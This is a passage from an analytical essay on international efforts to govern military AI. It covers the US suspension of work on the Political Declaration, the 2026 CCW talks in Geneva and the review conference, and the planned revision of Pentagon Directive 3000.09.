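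The United States does not appear to have explained publicly why it stayed out at A Coruña, so its motives can only be inferred. Just Security points to the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and accepts no constraint on AI beyond "any lawful use". It also cites a new defence strategy that dismisses the rules-based international order as a "cloud-castle" abstraction, and concludes that the administration has no interest in building international norms. This is the most convincing of the available explanations, because a government that wants no limits on military AI beyond existing law has little reason to promote good practices that go further.

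In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a Chinese analyst named Jin offers another explanation: the United States prefers to write rules in small groups of allies and wants to keep its obligations vague. The desire for vague obligations is plausible, but the preference for small groups fits badly with the fact that the United States had stopped using the declaration, which was the nearest thing to such a group.

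### Suspended, but not withdrawn

The exchanges arranged by the UN resolution took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Just Security calls it the most notable absentee and considers its absence consistent with the reasons it gave for its vote. Earlier that year, the United States had also opposed putting emerging technologies on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, so the commission could meet only informally. During 2025, however, US diplomats were still taking part in the UN-linked CCW talks on autonomous weapons, where they argued over definitions.

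There is no known official American statement announcing the suspension of work on the declaration. The claim rests on the two *Just Security* articles, one of which describes the process as "stopped" and the other as "suspended". The absence of a second plenary supports it. The date is less certain. The administration changed in January 2025, but the American submission to the UN that spring or later still presented the forum as active, although work could already have ended in practice by then.

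The United States has made no official statement of withdrawal either, though a government can end its endorsement simply by announcing that it no longer accepts the text. The submission is the latest known public official American text on the declaration, and it is wholly favourable. The United States is therefore most accurately described as an endorsing state that has stopped organising the work. This fits poorly with the commitments endorsing states made to continue discussions with one another and to promote the measures.

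The United States has given no public reason for stopping. Indifference to a Biden administration diplomatic project seems the more likely reason, though this is an inference. Hostility to the UN cannot explain the decision, and neither can disagreement with the principles behind the measures, because the Pentagon adopted its AI principles during Trump's first term and the American delegation was still praising them in late 2025.

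### What continues without Washington

The other endorsing states are still committed to the ten measures, and nothing prevents them from meeting without the United States, but there is no public sign that they have. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the REAIM summits, which middle powers have run from the start, take over some of the declaration's capacity-building work. Michael Horowitz helped shape the declaration at the Pentagon, so he has an interest in seeing its work survive, but the Pathways already address many of the same topics. The private exchanges between defence ministries would be harder to reproduce at a summit open to companies and campaigners.

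Kenya announced during the Geneva meetings in June that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, the first in Africa. In February, RSIS had found no indication that there would be another summit. The United States may still attend, since it has rejected a role for the UN but has not rejected REAIM.

Most states at the UN exchanges in Geneva wanted a new process open to every UN member, and many favoured a working group on military AI. China supported the idea. Russia, which had voted against the resolution but attended anyway, did not object to a dialogue as long as it ran by consensus and included all the major powers. It proposed the Disarmament Commission as the venue, knowing that the United States had just kept that body from meeting formally. In July, Just Security predicted that many governments would wait for the CCW's review conference in November 2026 before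 committing themselves.

The sponsors also have to settle how a new group would make decisions. A consensus rule might bring in Russia and perhaps, eventually, the United States, since each could block whatever it disliked. But it would also expose the group to the kind of deadlock that has held back the CCW.

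## Does it matter that the declaration is not binding?

Because the declaration is not binding, dozens of governments could agree to it within months, and the United States could later stop work on it without an announcement. It is harder to judge whether a binding text would have changed more, because there is no public evidence that the declaration has changed any army's practice. But twelve years of talks on binding rules for autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject, had produced none by the end of 2026.

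### The case for a non-binding text

Defenders of the declaration argue that armies mainly need help obeying humanitarian law, which already binds all of them. An army that does not know when its targeting software fails can hit civilians by accident, and a new legal duty would not prevent that without better testing and training.

The United States makes a similar case against a treaty on autonomous weapons. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, described by Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, it repeated that non-binding rules are faster to adopt and update and that autonomy can spare civilians. It added that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. The claim about civilians is hard to check because armies publish little about how such weapons perform.

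The declaration also covers much more than a treaty on autonomous weapons would, as a State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) soon after the launch. The article's example was a Pentagon project to combine sensor data from land, sea, air and space, identify targets and choose a weapon for each, while humans still fire the weapons. Most definitions would not count this as a weapon system. Armies already use such software on a large scale. On the first day of the American war with Iran, an Anthropic chatbot helped US forces to find almost 1,000 targets, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

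Another advantage of a non-binding declaration is speed. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Michael Horowitz's warning in February 2026 that UN negotiations on binding rules risked "becoming increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". But the declaration was quick partly because it requires little of states, and because the United States did not need the consent of the governments most likely to object.

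Horowitz and Kahn also value help for states with little expertise. A small defence ministry that buys software abroad may employ nobody who can test it, and could learn from an ally's earlier mistakes. Some campaigners for a treaty want this too, though they disagree with Horowitz and Kahn about whether good practice is enough. In *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to develop "common good practices" on testing, legal reviews and auditing, all of which the declaration covers.

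### Enforcement and vague wording

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, and Human Rights Watch both want binding rules on autonomous weapons. Anyone who shares their view will find the declaration a poor substitute, because no court can enforce it and no outsider can check whether states comply. The United States, for example, still endorsed the declaration during the war with Iran, so it should have defined what the chatbot was for, tested it for that use and trained the people who relied on it. It may have done all of this, but outsiders cannot tell, because measure F gives only defence personnel access to the records and the Pentagon decides what else to release.

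The best defence of a non-binding declaration is that a treaty would be hard to verify too. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can turn a weapon that needs an operator's approval into one that does not, and armies will not show their code to rivals. The CCW has no standing inspectorate even for the weapons it already regulates. Still, even if foreigners cannot check compliance, a treaty can give parliaments, courts and military lawyers much stronger grounds for challenging their own government than the declaration does.

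A related complaint is that words such as "appropriate" let each state judge itself. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic made a similar criticism of Directive 3000.09, whose central rule also uses "appropriate". In *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed*, published by the clinic, they argued that the directive lacked adequate controls and could make it easier to develop autonomous weapons.

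The complaint that "appropriate" is vague is justified, although no fixed standard would suit both a payroll program and a missile. Humanitarian law also uses vague terms, requiring commanders to take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm to civilians, but courts, military manuals and decades of practice have partly defined those terms. The declaration's working groups could have started to define "appropriate", but they published nothing. The endorsing states could still do so without changing the text.

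### Does it draw support away from a treaty?

Stop Killer Robots feared in 2023 that, if governments could show concern about military AI by endorsing good practice through the declaration, fewer of them might press for new law. The State Department denied that this was the purpose and told Breaking Defense that the declaration was meant to augment the UN talks.

Events since then mostly favour the State Department. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), a record 76 states supported moving to treaty negotiations by September 2026. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then formally proposed negotiations. Of these seven, Austria, Belgium and Ireland had endorsed the declaration.

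Support for a treaty might have grown faster without the declaration, but no government is known to have given up on a treaty because of it. Türkiye, which endorsed the declaration, shares the American preference for guidelines over a treaty, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. But so does India, which was not among the early endorsers. The United States opposed a treaty long before it wrote the declaration.

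### Absent powers and changes of government

Ruben Brekelmans's "prisoner's dilemma" applies to the declaration as well as to REAIM. Governments may hesitate to restrain their own armies while China and Russia promise nothing. The usual answer is that most of the measures serve an army's own interests whatever its rivals do. Software that mistakes tractors for tanks wastes missiles, and software that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones can lead an army to attack its own troops. This answer is convincing for training and basic testing but weaker for senior approval, which takes time that an army may decide it cannot spare if it believes it is losing a race.

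A new government can also drop a political promise more easily than it can leave a treaty. Hiebert, writing after the A Coruña summit, argued that both the United States and China were abandoning initiatives on military AI, and the suspension of American work on the declaration fits that description. The United States stopped organising the declaration's meetings without making a statement. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which left the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026, had to win votes in parliament, give formal notice and wait six months.

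Hiebert's remedy is for middle powers to sustain a code of conduct on autonomous weapons until the military powers see its value. The other endorsing states could do this with the declaration, but they have not publicly tried.

### Looking for effects

No endorsing state appears to have published a national policy, legal review or progress report that it attributes to the declaration. The closest is Austria's 2025 account of sharing best practices, which shows that meetings took place but not that any military changed its practices. Governments may have made changes privately, but they promised to release information about implementation, so the lack of such reports after three years suggests that the declaration has had little effect.

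Even evidence that a state complies would not show that the declaration changed its behavior. The United States and its NATO allies already had similar principles when the declaration appeared. If Britain tests its targeting software well, it might have done so without the declaration.

A better test would be an endorsing state outside NATO that had no policy on military AI before 2023. If its defence ministry adopted the declaration's wording, or set up legal reviews after talking to one of the working groups, the declaration would probably deserve some credit. No such case is publicly known.

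This does not prove that a non-binding text cannot work, because the working groups had only ten months between the plenary and the change of administration in Washington. That is little time for a defence ministry to write a policy, let alone test software under it. A treaty with the same measures might have achieved just as little in that time, although its obligations would have survived the change of administration unless the United States formally withdrew.

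### The binding route: Geneva, September 2026

The CCW's group of experts had until September 2026 to agree on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Delegations still disagreed sharply when the group's first session of the year closed on 6 March, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position hardened over the next six months. The United States formally approached at least six governments to win support for its view of the draft.

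The group adopted a text in the early hours of 5 September. On 26 September, the *Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, citing three people familiar with the talks and documents it had reviewed. The UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes, according to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Chinese-language summary from the state news agency Xinhua.

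Human Rights Watch had already listed most of the deletions on 7 September. The loss of the requirement for humans to review targets, the most striking of them, rests on the *Post*'s report. Neither account makes clear which of the two countries asked for which change. Several of the deleted ideas have counterparts in the declaration:

| Removed from the Geneva text | Counterpart in the declaration |
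|---|---|
| Systems should be predictable and reliable | Defined uses and testing (H and I) |
| Explainability and traceability | Auditable methods, data and documentation (F) |
| Ethical considerations | General principle that military AI should be ethical |
| References to design and development | Several measures apply to development |
| International law in general, narrowed to humanitarian law | Legal steps under international law (B) |
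| Human review of targets identified by AI before an attack | None |

The United States thus helped weaken a text containing ideas it had asked other countries to endorse three years earlier. The change of administration explains some of this. Also, although neither text was binding, the Geneva text could become the basis of a treaty, whereas the declaration was never meant to become law. Defenders of the declaration can argue, probably correctly, that governments promise more when they do not fear legal consequences. Critics can answer, probably also correctly, that such promises require little of them.

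Even the weakened Geneva text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. It goes further on human control and judgment than the November version of the declaration, which calls for training that enables personnel to make informed judgments about using a system but does not make such control and judgment a condition of complying with the law.

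### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members began meeting again on 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Most backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument instead.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold's organisation, Lex International, advocates a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches the news reports. By Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. On Friday "protocol" became "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand, and later just "instrument". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly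 rejected both, and by half past three they had been removed.

The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the rules they propose could be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). António Guterres's 2026 deadline for a treaty will pass without one.

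Løvold blames both the United States and Russia in his headline, but by his account, Russia refused the decisive words. He concludes that both got what they wanted, a process that either can veto. That is only partly true of the United States, which had asked for five years and for a text that would definitely not be binding.

The consensus rule contributed more to this result than the aim of writing binding law did. A majority of states could write a treaty outside the CCW, as earlier coalitions did for landmines, and Løvold urges governments to look outside it. Such a treaty could contain firm prohibitions, but Russia and the United States would probably not join. Its supporters would then face the same complaint they make about the declaration, that major powers are absent.

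### The rewriting of Directive 3000.09

The American policy behind parts of the declaration is changing too. On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gives the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews of it, citing the speed of AI development. The update must ensure that the armed forces adopt AI deliberately and that their systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

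In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC considers the memorandum part of a push to adopt AI faster and accuses it of paying only "lip service" to rights and privacy law. The order to update the directive does not by itself remove any safeguard. But a January Pentagon memo, quoted by Hiebert, calls for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, and the directive's two rounds of senior review are an obvious candidate for elimination.

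The 90 days ended on 3 September, during the final week of the Geneva talks. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, and there is no sign that it has since. According to Xinhua's summary, the *Post* noted that several provisions of the 2023 directive resembled those deleted in Geneva. American diplomats may have wanted to avoid endorsing language that the Pentagon was about to drop, though no official is known to have said so.

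The declaration's measures do not depend on the directive, so a new directive would not change them, but it could change whether the United States still follows them. The Pentagon could replace the current reviewers with a single senior official and still satisfy measure C, which does not specify who must give approval, but abolishing senior oversight of autonomous weapons would break that measure. Weakening training rules could conflict with measure G, and ending checks on critical safety features after a system changes could conflict with measure I. Dropping "appropriate levels of human judgment" would break none of the ten measures, because the United States and its partners had already removed that phrase from the declaration in November 2023.

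Other endorsing states would lose something as well, because the 2023 directive is a detailed public example of how a large military can apply measures that are otherwise very general. A ministry could still copy the old version, but it would have more trouble persuading its generals to accept safeguards that the Pentagon had abandoned.
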